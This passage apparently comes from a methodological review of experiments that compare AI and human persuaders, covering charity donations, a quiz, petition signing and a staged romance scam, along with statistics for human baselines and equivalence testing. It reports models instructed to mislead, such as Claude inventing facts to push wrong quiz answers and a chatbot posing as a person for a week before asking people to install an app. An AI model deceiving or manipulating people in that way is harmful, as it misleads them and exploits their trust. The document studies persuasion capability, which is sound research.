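Tests of advice and tests of fundraising therefore measure different things, even if both end with a gift to charity. A null result with a neutral advisor doesn't show that the model is a poor fundraiser, and Claude's success as a fundraiser doesn't show that people who ask a chatbot for advice will give more. The instructions may not explain all of the difference in results, because the two experiments also differed in the model, the charity, the sum and whether participants knew they were talking to an AI. Testing one model with both sets of instructions, and the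 same prize and charity, would show how much the instructions matter.

*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), by contrast, reports that players in economic games were more generous after advice from people than after advice from AI. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. In the published version, Babin and Chauhan (2026) describe the human advice as more specific and more concerned with social norms. Maier and colleagues' averages differ in the same direction, but the £2.5 gap is well within the margin of error. The advice in the games was also one-way, so the AI could not agree with a plan the player had described.

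Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether their advisor was human, and said that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT knew it was an AI, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed the advisor was human. More than a third of the human baseline therefore came from people who thought or suspected they were talking to a machine. The donation results were the same among those who believed their advisor was human, but there were only about 96 of them, too few to detect a modest difference.

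### Convincing advice and actual gifts

Participants rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and found the model more rational and trustworthy. The model wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the humans, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. Participants' donations did not reflect these differences.

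Participants thought the model had changed their minds slightly more than a human advisor had. They may have meant that it changed their view of the charity rather than how much to give, or some may have raised their gifts while others lowered them.

People may also call advice convincing because they already agree with it, in which case it can change their opinion little. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but these ratings differed substantially from how much their opinions changed.

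Ratings and gifts can also go together. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraiser experiment, Claude was ahead of the canvassers on both. In their petition experiments, however, how much people felt they had learned didn't predict whether they acted.

Caffier and colleagues' participants gave more to posts they rated as more persuasive, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. Part of this correlation may come from differences between people rather than posts. Religious participants, for instance, tended to rate posts higher and donate more. If generous people rate every post highly, ratings and donations will be correlated even when all the posts are equally effective.

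Participants correctly rated the model's posts as more persuasive than the human ones, but their ratings were a poor guide to the effect of personalisation. In the second experiment, they rated the model's generic posts clearly above those aimed at the wrong kind of person, yet donated about the same amount in response to both. Personalised posts raised almost a quarter more money than the generic versions, but neither the model's personalised posts nor the human ones were rated significantly higher.

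## Quiz answers, petitions and a staged scam

Other researchers have measured persuasion using requests instead of donations, counting how often people choose a suggested quiz answer, sign a petition or install an app. If models do as well at these tasks as at fundraising, they probably have a general skill at getting people to comply. Otherwise, a donation test may measure little more than skill at fundraising.

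A model outperformed humans in both the quiz and app experiments, as it did in the comparison with professional fundraisers. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but they provide the best evidence so far on whether a change in people's opinions predicts a change in their behavior.

### Right and wrong answers

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion with a ten-question online quiz in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They revised the paper in 2026 under a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

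The first experiment took place in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans. A control group of 180 took the quiz alone. Two groups of about 350 took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

Every question had two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted "The Scream" or "The Ballet of the Swan". The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the persuader was privately told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and the quiz taker knew only that the advice might not help. The pair had up to three minutes per question, and each had to write at least two messages.

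Every participant received £5, and the researchers paid a £10 bonus to each of the 50 most successful human persuaders and the 50 most accurate of the quiz takers who had a persuader.

| | Human persuader | Claude | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested answer, all questions | 59.9% | 67.5% | |
| Chose it when it was right | 85.1% | 88.6% | |
| Chose it when it was wrong | 35.4% | 45.7% | |
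| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The first three rows show compliance, and the last two show accuracy. The two measures differ slightly because nobody knew the answers to the forecasts yet. To measure compliance, the researchers treated a continuation of the recent trend as the right answer. To measure accuracy, they waited to see what happened.

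People with no persuader got 70% of the questions right, which makes a compliance rate of 85% less impressive. Compared with that control group, human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for the wrong one. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, so its effect was about 1.6 times the humans' when it told the truth and almost twice as large when it lied.

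Claude's lead was also more robust when it argued for wrong answers. Twelve questions were so easy that more than 90% of the control group answered them correctly. Without those questions, Claude's lead in compliance was still about 10 percentage points for wrong answers, but only 2.7 points for right ones, which is not statistically significant.

Both AI and human persuaders readily invented facts. When asked to convince people that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle, Claude claimed that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour. One human persuader said the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

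The 2025 abstract also reports that truthful persuasion raised earnings and deceptive persuasion lowered them. But nearly every quiz taker received both kinds, and the bonus went to the people who were most accurate overall. If the persuader argued for the right answer half of the time, people who talked to Claude got about 69% of the whole quiz right, compared with 70% for people who had a human persuader or none. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so having a persuader probably made little difference to the average quiz taker's earnings.

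### What the revision changed

The original abstract concluded that AI's persuasion capabilities "already exceed" those of humans with a financial incentive. The revised abstract no longer mentions earnings and describes the advantage as dependent on the model, whether it is telling the truth and how long the interaction has lasted.

One reason for the change is a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3. Of the 559 participants, 374 took the quiz while DeepSeek tried to persuade them, and 185 took it alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek raised participants' accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

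Schoenegger and colleagues had no time to recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only question types that both experiments shared. The overall compliance rate was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with the humans, and the difference was not significant. DeepSeek did significantly better only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%).

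The human results in this comparison come from an earlier experiment by the same research team, so the quiz takers in the second experiment may have known more trivia or trusted their partners less than those in the first. This problem doesn't affect the result for Claude.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. Compliance with the human persuaders stayed about the same throughout. Claude's decline came mainly from questions where it argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because quiz takers noticed it was misleading them. After people had kept a right answer with at least 80% confidence despite Claude's arguments, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

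This is a reason to be careful when comparing the quiz with a donation test. A donation test usually makes one request about one charity, and the persuadee can't check the persuader's claims before deciding, so it resembles the start of the quiz, when Claude's lead was largest. A charity that contacts the same donors every month may be more like the end of the quiz.

The revised paper suggests that Claude was more persuasive partly because it sounded more certain. It used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and this was the only one of several message features that explained a statistically significant part of its lead. But these words accounted for only 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead. Message length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, though the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, so length may still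 be the main reason for its lead, as the experiments with debaters also suggest.

At the end, 91% of the people who had talked to Claude identified it as an AI, while only 49% of those with a human persuader recognised that they had talked to a person. Quiz takers who mistook a human for an AI complied about as much as those who didn't. In the 2020 experiment with the chatbot Jessie, by contrast, people who thought their partner was human gave more often. Quiz takers may care less about who is giving the answer than donors care about who is asking for money, but the quiz comparison was also too small to detect a modest difference.

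### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuaders on a more public act, signing petitions. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Some took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different people.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, pig farming and child poverty. An AI then tried to persuade them to sign it. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

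Participants could also help the organisation financially. In the first experiment, they could give it part of their bonus, or click a button up to 100 times to raise 3p for it per click. They could then redirect the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the second experiment, they decided who should receive 25p from the researchers.

| What people did | Change compared with a neutral chat |
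|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Gave part of their bonus | +8p, or 4.9% of the bonus |
| Clicked to raise money | +2.3 clicks |
| Kept the money with the organisation | +11.3 percentage points |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Signed the petition | +19.7 percentage points |
| Sent the 25p to the organisation | +6.1 percentage points |

The result for clicking is the weakest because it is no longer significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. The other results were fairly consistent across petitions.

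The 12.8 points for signing and the 4.9% for giving measure different things, so they don't show that signing is more than twice as easy to influence. Someone either signs or doesn't, whereas a person who gives a tenth of their bonus adds only a tenth as much to the average as someone who gives all of it. The models were also told to get a signature, not a donation, so the extra 8p was a side effect and is weak evidence of how much the same models could raise if they asked for money.

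It is also unclear why the effect on signing was so much larger in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, new persuasion strategies and some new petitions there. Better strategies can't be the whole reason, because giving facts about the issue, which they tried in both experiments, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a person would have collected more signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the AI's effects were as large or larger in many cases. But those experiments varied greatly in causes, participants and methods, which makes them an even less precise baseline than the 2019 donation corpus.

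### Opinions and signatures

Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the chat, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether the AI persuaders that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures.

The first experiment compared 15 versions of the persuader, made by giving each of five models three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation is significantly different from zero.

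These correlations are based on very few data points. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval of about −0.60 to 0.79. The data don't rule out a fairly strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

Random error could also hide a link. Each of the 15 versions had only about 430 participants, so its measured effect on signing could be off by nearly five percentage points in either direction. If the versions' true effects differed by only two or three points, their measured ranking would mostly reflect chance.

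Still, 15 versions were enough to show a strong correlation (0.87) between how much people felt they had learned from a version and how much it changed their opinions. The correlation between felt learning and signing was −0.15.

The results for individual strategies are better evidence that a larger change in opinion does not always come with a larger change in action, because each comparison uses hundreds or thousands of people instead of a handful of data points. In the first experiment, instructing the models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for more varied instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 points. In the second, facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting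 the model combine all the other strategies.

All eight strategies clearly increased petition signing, including some that had no detectable effect on opinions. Those strategies would have looked ineffective if the experiment had measured only opinions.

The reason may be that the AI affected supporters and non-supporters differently. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Supporters don't need more arguments for protecting trees, but they may need a prompt to sign something today. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether supporters' opinions stayed the same only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and found that this didn't explain the pattern. But the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

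Donations to a children's charity probably depend on supporters too. If so, a study of opinions is a poor way to choose a model for fundraising, because a model that persuades sceptics with dozens of facts might raise less money than one that helps sympathetic people decide how much to give.

### A week of texting

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) staged part of a romance scam, a fraud in which someone befriends a stranger online and eventually takes their money. They published the study at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026, and Greenberg (2026) reported it for the magazine Wired in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*.

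The 22 participants each texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a chatbot that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the participants thought that both were people and that the study was about how relationships form online. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

About ten participants (46%) installed the chatbot's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the chatbot's compliance rate significantly higher but report no statistical test of the difference.

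Whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report either. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the chatbot's, then six people installed only the chatbot's app and nobody installed only the human's, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If no one installed both, then ten people installed only the chatbot's app and four installed only the human's, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

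The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the chatbot a productivity app. Greenberg reports that the researchers did this because identical requests might have made participants suspicious. But some people who would try a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. The researchers could have removed this problem, while keeping the requests different, by having the partners swap apps for half of the participants.

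No one tested how many people would install an app for a partner they had only just met, either, so we can't tell from the 46% how much difference the week of texting made. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study also dropped out before the end. Everyone had both partners, so the dropouts couldn't have left one partner with more cooperative people than the other, but those who stayed may have enjoyed texting strangers more than most people do.

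The human baseline was weaker than the Wired article suggests. Greenberg writes that the researchers call the human partner an expert in romance scams. According to the paper, the human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and participated as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of experience and would probably do better.

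### What compliance costs, and who was paid for it

The acts in these experiments cost the persuadee different things, and the human persuaders had different reasons to try hard.

| Act | Cost to the persuadee | Human persuaders | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a quiz answer | A lower chance of a £10 bonus, if the answer is wrong | Untrained online participants | £10 for the best 50 |
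| Signing a petition | Giving a name and email address, and receiving emails | None | Not applicable |
| Installing an app | A little time and effort | University staff with six hours' training | None reported |

The quiz involves money but is the least like a donation test. Quiz takers want the right answer, so those convinced by the persuader will normally choose the suggested answer, whereas a convinced donor may still keep the money. The quiz therefore measures something closer to belief than to willingness to give up money. The penalty for a wrong answer is small, and bonuses for quiz takers with a persuader averaged about 71p per person, or 7p per question.

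A petition is closer to a donation because a person can agree with the cause and still refuse to sign. But signing costs no money, and in Google DeepMind's policy studies, the same conversations affected signing without a detectable effect on giving. Signature counts are therefore a poor basis for choosing a fundraising chatbot.

Installing an app at a friend's request is mostly a favour. It may show trust in the person asking, but Gressel and colleagues warn that their 46% figure doesn't predict how many people would lose money to a scam.

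The human persuaders in the quiz had no training and only a modest incentive. About one in seven won the £10 bonus, an average of £1.40 per persuader. The partners in the scam study had training but no reported bonus. Better-paid or more experienced people might have narrowed the model's lead in either experiment. Low pay probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though, because the professional canvassers had much larger rewards and still raised less than the AI.

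## Comparing donation results across studies

The donation tests differ from one another almost as much as they differ from quizzes and petitions. Leaving aside simulated donors and invented charities, these are the main ones:

| Test | Persuadees | Money at stake | Charity | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | 1,017 conversations, Mechanical Turk | Up to the full task payment | Save the Children | Amount typed in private |
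| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 790, Mechanical Turk | Up to the full $2 task payment | Save the Children | Whether they gave |
| Money Talks in *Gemma 2*, 2024 | Number not reported, Prolific | £20 bonus | Not named | Amount they agreed to give |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions, 2026 | 8,000, Prolific | Bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 | Organisation behind the petition | Part of the bonus given |
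| Caffier and colleagues, 2026 | 658 and 642, Prolific | 10-cent bonus | Six cancer charities | Amount given to each |
| Maier and colleagues, 2026 | 423, Prolific | £97 lottery prize | Against Malaria Foundation | Amount to give if they won |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraisers, 2026 | 2,888, Prolific | £1 bonus | Save the Children | Share of the bonus given |

They also differ in who did the persuading and what the researchers could compare the result with:

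| Test | Human persuaders and their pay | No-persuasion control | Did persuadees know if the persuader was human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2019 | Crowd workers, no bonus reported | None | Presumably |
| Shi, 2020 | None | None | Saw "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" |
| Money Talks, 2024 | None | Asked without a chat | Not reported |
| Hackenburg, petitions, 2026 | None | Neutral chat with an AI | Not reported |
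| Caffier, 2026 | 16 students, pay not reported; then 164 Prolific workers, $1 each and $10 for the ten best posts | None | No |
| Maier, 2026 | About 150 participants, no reward for larger gifts | No advice | Yes |
| Hackenburg, fundraisers, 2026 | 18 canvassers, £140 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000 | Neutral chat with an AI | No |

Only the last two tests had both humans and a control group, and in one of them the humans were advisors who had not been told to raise money. A team that wants to compare a new model with people therefore has to hire persuaders or use an older result, usually the 54% from the 2019 corpus.

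### When 60% is worse than 54%

In the corpus, 545 of 1,017 persuadees (53.6%) donated, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50.5% to 56.7%. If a new model got donations from 60% of 1,000 persuadees, the gap of about six points would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.004.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part. Using it to compare the two studies assumes that both recruited the same kind of people and gave them the same decision. Adding more conversations would not correct for differences in either.

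Now suppose that the new study had a control group, and that 50% of it gave without any persuasion. The model's persuasive effect is then 10 points. The corpus has no control group, so the human effect depends on a number that nobody measured:

| | Would give without persuasion | Gave after persuasion | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Corpus, if 50% would have given anyway | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
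| Corpus, if 30% would have given anyway | 30% | 54% | 24 points |

In the last case, the humans were more than twice as persuasive as the model, although fewer people gave to them.

The two effects are equal if about 44% of the corpus's persuadees would have given without persuasion. The nearest thing to evidence is the 42% of persuaders who gave, which is too close to 44% to show which effect is larger, even if persuaders were a good substitute for a control group. The model's 10-point effect is also uncertain. With 500 people in the control group, its margin of error would be about five points, so the rate at which the two effects are equal could be anywhere from 38% to 49%.

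### Lessons from medical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare patients on a new treatment with the records of earlier patients. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials*, looked at six treatments that had been tested both against historical controls and in randomised trials. The treatment did better than the control in 44 of 56 trials with historical controls, but in only 10 of 50 randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, so the difference came mainly from the historical control patients, who did worse than the randomised ones.

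In medicine, comparing a new treatment's results with those of earlier patients tends to favour the new treatment, partly because general care improves and doctors choose healthier patients for trials. In donation tests, the bias could go either way, because people who sign up in 2026 could be more or less generous than those who signed up in 2019.

In *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976), the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed conditions for using historical controls. The earlier group should have had the same standard treatment, entry rules and method of evaluation, and similar characteristics. The same organisation should have run both studies, with largely the same investigators.

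The chatbot experiment by Shi and colleagues comes close to this ideal. Several of the same researchers used the same website, charity and questionnaires soon after collecting the corpus. But they changed the eligibility rules and told people beforehand that donations would come out of their pay, although they describe the chatbot as "the only difference" from the 2019 task. The chatbot could also end the conversation once someone agreed to donate, whereas the human pairs had to complete ten turns.

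The baseline can shift even when an experiment is repeated more closely. Caffier and colleagues ran two experiments on the same website, with the same national quotas, bonus and procedure. The share of participants who gave something fell from 89.8% in the first to 77.3% in the second. That drop of 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about four points, is about twice the gap between 60% and 54%. The researchers had replaced the human-written half of the posts, and weaker posts may explain part of the drop, but the model's posts came from the same pool both times. Comparing a new model's result from the second experiment with the human result from the first would have underrated the model.

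### Differences that move a baseline

Some differences between studies have a known direction, and for a few there is evidence of their size.

**Earned money and windfalls.** The 2019 and 2020 persuadees gave from their pay, whereas most later ones gave from a bonus. In *Easy Come, Easy Go* (2013), Carlsson, He and Martinsson asked people to donate to a charity either from money they had earned or from a windfall. People gave more from the windfall, both in the laboratory and outside it. The effect can be very large when the recipient is a stranger. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had people divide $10 or $40 with a stranger. Fewer than a fifth kept everything when the researchers had given them the money, but at least 70% did when they had earned it by answering test questions.

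Models in studies that offer a bonus therefore probably have an easier task than the 2019 persuaders did. The size of the difference is unclear because Prolific workers may think of a bonus as part of their pay.

**The size of the stake.** In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, so it gives the best evidence on stakes among these tests. Persuasion raised gifts by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with £2 or £4. If the four groups were equally large, the increase for people with 50p or £1 was about 4p, a third as much. As a share of the bonus, however, the increase was about 4% for the larger bonuses and 5% or 6% for the smaller ones, a difference that could easily be due to rounding and chance.

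This suggests that effects on the donation share carry over between small stakes better than effects in pence. But the stakes went no higher than £4, and the models were asking for signatures, not money. *Stake Size Effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game Offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), a meta-analysis of experiments on sharing money, found that people give away a slightly smaller share of larger sums.

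Raw shares vary much more than that between studies. Participants gave away 71% of their ten cents in the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, 31% of a possible £97 when Maier and colleagues offered them no advice, and 13% of £20 in the Money Talks control group. Differences in the stake can't explain all of this variation, because the £97 group gave a larger share than the £20 group. Lottery prizes are a special case because most participants never have to pay what they promise. If 400 people compete for one prize, promising £30 of it costs each of them 7.5p on average.

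**Who takes part.** Age alone could shift the donation rate by several percentage points. Older people in the corpus gave more often, and if the researchers measured age in years, a group ten years older would have a donation rate of about 58.5% instead of 53.6%. Age differences of this size between studies are normal. More than half of the people who talked to Shi and colleagues' chatbot were 35 or younger, while the average age was 45 in Caffier and colleagues' first experiment and 47 in their second.

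Country also matters, as Google DeepMind's policy studies found, and the year may matter too. In the 2020 chatbot experiment, 81% of participants described themselves as light users of bots. People in a 2026 study have presumably used bots much more, which might make them more relaxed when a bot asks for money or quicker to refuse.

How much people give depends partly on who receives the money. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games*, found that people gave about 10% of their money to an anonymous student but about 30% to the American Red Cross. Charities differ less from one another than from a student, but familiarity still seems to matter, since Caffier and colleagues found that people gave somewhat more to charities they already knew (a correlation of 0.15). A popular charity raises donations from persuaded and unpersuaded people alike, and may leave a persuader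 less room to increase them.

The corpus required conversations of ten turns, while the typical conversation in the fundraiser experiment lasted five. None of the tests in the tables randomly assigned different minimum lengths, so we don't know how much length affects donations. In the 2020 experiment, the chatbot's opening questions made no significant difference to the donation rate, which hints that length may have little effect. A long minimum also affects who is counted, since people who quit early never reach the donation question.

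Dropouts and exclusions can raise a study's donation rate. If a study starts with 1,100 people, loses 100 who would have given nothing, and gets gifts from 600 of the rest, its donation rate is 60%. Counting everyone would make it 54.5%, so losing 9% of participants can produce almost the whole lead in the example. Caffier and colleagues excluded 9.2% of the people who completed their first experiment because they had given the same answer to every question about a post's persuasiveness. In the second, they excluded 5.9%. The excluded participants may have been as generous as the others, and exclusions do less harm to a comparison within one experiment, where the same rule applies to both groups.

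Papers may count a promise in the chat, a willingness to donate on a rating scale, or a deduction from a participant's pay as a "donation". Many people in the corpus broke their promises, so a new model scored on promises in chat transcripts could appear to beat a human baseline of paid donations by a wide margin without being more persuasive.

### If both studies have a control group

If each study has a control group, researchers can compare the effects of persuasion instead of raw donation results. This comparison removes the influence of anything that raises donations by the same amount with and without persuasion. However, an older or richer group of persuadees might respond differently to persuasion, and a control group can't correct for that.

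This indirect comparison also requires four times as many people, across the two studies, as a direct comparison with the same precision. It involves four groups instead of two, and the random errors of all four add up, so each group must be twice as large.

The professional fundraisers had an effect of 6.6 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. If another team tested a new model against its own control group and got an equally precise estimate, the margin of error for the difference between the model and the fundraisers would be √(5² + 5²), or about seven points. The model would have to beat its control group by roughly 14 points before the team could conclude that it was better than the fundraisers.

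### What "as good as a person" requires

The lack of a significant difference between a model's result and the human one doesn't show that the model is as good as a person, because small studies rarely detect differences between persuaders. Suppose 53% of 150 people donate when the persuader is a model, and 54% of another 150 donate when the persuader is human. Those results are consistent with the model being anywhere from 12 points worse to 10 points better.

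To show that two persuaders are about equally good, researchers first have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, called the equivalence margin. If they choose five points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. To show that a model is at least as good as a person, which is called non-inferiority, the interval only has to stay above −5.

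Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose one that their result meets. Maier and colleagues found that people gave £2.5 less after the model's advice than after a person's, with a 90% interval from about £7 less to £2 more, or −7 to +2 percentage points of the prize. This result shows equivalence with a margin of ten points but not with a margin of five. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the fundraiser experiment's follow-up, people who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 points more of a new bonus than those who had talked with canvassers (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). That result also depends on the margin, and would pass with five points but fail with three.

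A sensible margin also depends on the size of the human effect. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points, so a model that fell five points short of them would raise it by only 1.6, and few charities would consider that as good as a canvasser. In trials of new drugs, researchers often set the margin at no more than half the established drug's effect. They can't apply that rule to the 2019 corpus because the human effect there is unknown.

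Small margins need many people. The usual formula for the number in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two donation rates, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

For rates a little above 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.495. Detecting a difference of five points then requires 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,550 people in each group. Showing equivalence within five points requires about 1,700 in each group, even if the two persuaders are equally effective. Using 2.5 points instead of five quadruples both numbers.

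Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their time, budget and the Prolific pool allowed, rather than basing their sample size on such a calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader. That was more than enough to detect a gap of 14.7 points, but it would not have been enough to show that an AI and the canvassers were within two or three points of each other.

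### Many conversations, few persuaders

These formulas assume that every conversation is independent, but conversations with the same human persuader tend to resemble each other. Researchers measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is the part of the variation in gifts that comes from differences between persuaders. The variance of the average then grows by this factor:

1 + (conversations per persuader − 1) × intraclass correlation

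The 18 canvassers held 1,019 conversations, or about 57 each. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 56 × 0.01 = 1.56, so the conversations give about as much precision as 650 independent ones.

Adding more conversations per canvasser provides less and less new information. If the correlation is 0.01, the same 18 canvassers would need more than 600 conversations each, about 11,000 in total, to provide as much information as 1,550 independent conversations. With 43 canvassers, 57 conversations each would be enough, or about 2,450 in total. If the correlation were 0.05, even an unlimited number of conversations by 18 canvassers would provide only as much information as 360 independent ones. A team that wants a precise human baseline should therefore pay for more persuaders before paying for more conversations per persuader.

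The real correlation may be smaller. In the experiments on opinions, the standard deviation between human persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points on the 100-point scale, which implies a correlation well below 0.01. The donation experiment could be different, since a few canvassers may be especially good at asking for money.

A model has no such variation between persuaders, which makes its result narrower rather than better. Fifteen hundred conversations with one model and one prompt give a precise estimate for that combination, but little evidence about the next version of either.

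### One result, several measures

Two studies can also appear to disagree because they report different measures. The figures below are invented:

| | Donation probability | Mean gift among givers | Mean share of £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 45% | 40p | 18% |
| Persuader A | 70% | 30p | 21% |
| Persuader B | 50% | 60p | 30% |

A's effect on the donation probability is 25 points and B's is five, so A is five times as persuasive by that measure. But A's effect on the donation share is three points and B's is 12, so B is four times as persuasive by share. Readers can't see this reversal if a paper reports only one of the measures, or if they compare A's donation probability from one paper with B's from another.

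The comparison depends just as much on whether researchers measure donations in pounds or as a share of the money available. In *Gemma 2*, people who talked with the model gave £1.11 more than the control group, although the difference could be due to chance. The professional canvassers added 6.6p. The £1.11 difference is 17 times as large as the canvassers' 6.6p, but it is slightly smaller as a share of the money available, at 5.6% compared with 6.6%.

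Ratios are also hard to compare because they depend on how many people give without persuasion. If one persuader raises the donation rate from 20% to 30% and another raises it from 60% to 72%, the first increases the number of donors by half and the second by only a fifth. Yet the second adds more donors per 100 people (12 against 10) and wins over 30% of those who would otherwise have given nothing, compared with 12.5% for the first. Ratios of persuasive effects, such as the "more than 3x" in the fundraiser experiment, are even less stable when the smaller effect is close to zero.

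No single measure is right for every purpose, so the practical solution is to publish the individual gifts and let others calculate what they need. Hackenburg and colleagues have released the data behind all of their results. They withheld most of the transcripts, partly because people had mentioned personal details and partly because conversations labelled with their outcomes could help someone train a more persuasive model. A human baseline doesn't need the transcripts. For other researchers to reuse it, a study has to report:

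- every persuadee's gift, including zeros, with the maximum they could have given
- what people gave in a control group that faced the same question without persuasion
- where the money came from, when people learned about it, and whether the researchers collected the gifts
- an anonymous code for each persuader and persuadee, so that others can account for repeated participation
- the persuaders' experience, training, pay and bonuses
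- the charity, the exact wording of the request, the limits on the conversation, and what persuadees knew about their partner
- the recruitment site, country and dates, along with persuadees' ages and their willingness to give before the conversation
- how many people the researchers assigned to each group, and how many of them dropped out or were excluded at each stage
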